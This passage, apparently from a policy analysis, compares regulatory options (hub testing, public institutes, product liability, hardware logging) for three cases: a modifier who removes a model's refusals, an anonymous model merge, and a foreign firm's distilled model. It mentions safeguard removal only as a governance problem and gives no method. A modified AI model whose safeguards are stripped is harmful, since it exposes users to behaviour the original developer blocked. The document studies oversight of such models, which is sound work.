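| Modifier answers | The modifier, who already knows the refusals are gone; a penalty if someone identifies them | The uploader, by comparing the merge with its parents; nobody to penalise | The firm, from its training records; a regulator could fine it or restrict sales |
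| Hacker and Holweg's shared compliance | The modifier, by repeating Northgate's tests; clear grounds for a penalty | The uploader, by comparing the merge with Alder; nobody to penalise | The firm, with a presumption that the student is as capable as its teacher; fines or restricted sales |
| Change of behaviour or purpose | The modifier, from a refusal test; a purpose trigger would miss the change | Whoever first uses the merge for a high-risk purpose, from tests of the product; fines | The firm, or a customer with a high-risk use; fines |
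| Large hubs test popular models | The hub, from the weights; a penalty for the hub | The hub, without needing to know the uploader; a penalty for the hub | The hub, if the firm publishes the weights; otherwise nobody |
| Public institutes | An institute, by testing Alder without safeguards; no penalty | Probably nobody | An institute, if the model is important enough; no penalty |
| Gomes's layered governance | Nobody through hardware, because the run is too small to log | Nobody through hardware, because merging involves almost no training | An authority, from a record of the training run if the firm's chips keep one; limits on the chips |
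| Product liability | Any company that sells a product containing the model, from its own tests; damages after an injury | The same | The firm, its importer or its EU representative, from whatever the firm discloses; damages after an injury |

When a modifier cheaply removes a model's safeguards, the best protection is a test that Northgate or a public institute has already done, because the modifier has no interest in doing one. A hub's label would mainly help people who download the modified model without knowing that its safeguards are gone.

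Only the hub and the start-up can realistically test the anonymous merge. Most merges of sound, harmless models are about as safe as their parents, so requiring every uploader to do a full assessment would place a heavy burden on hobbyists and researchers for little benefit. A hub could mark a merge as untested until somebody ran a basic check, and the start-up would then know that it had to run one before giving the model to patients.

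The foreign firm is easier to identify, and Hacker and Holweg's presumption would make it harder to argue that a small student model needs little testing. The presumption may often be wrong, since a student can learn maths from its teacher without learning the teacher's biology, but the firm could rebut it by publishing test results. Regulators have the most influence if the firm wants European customers. If it only publishes the weights and has no business in Europe, they can do little to make it test anything, and a public institute would have to do the testing.
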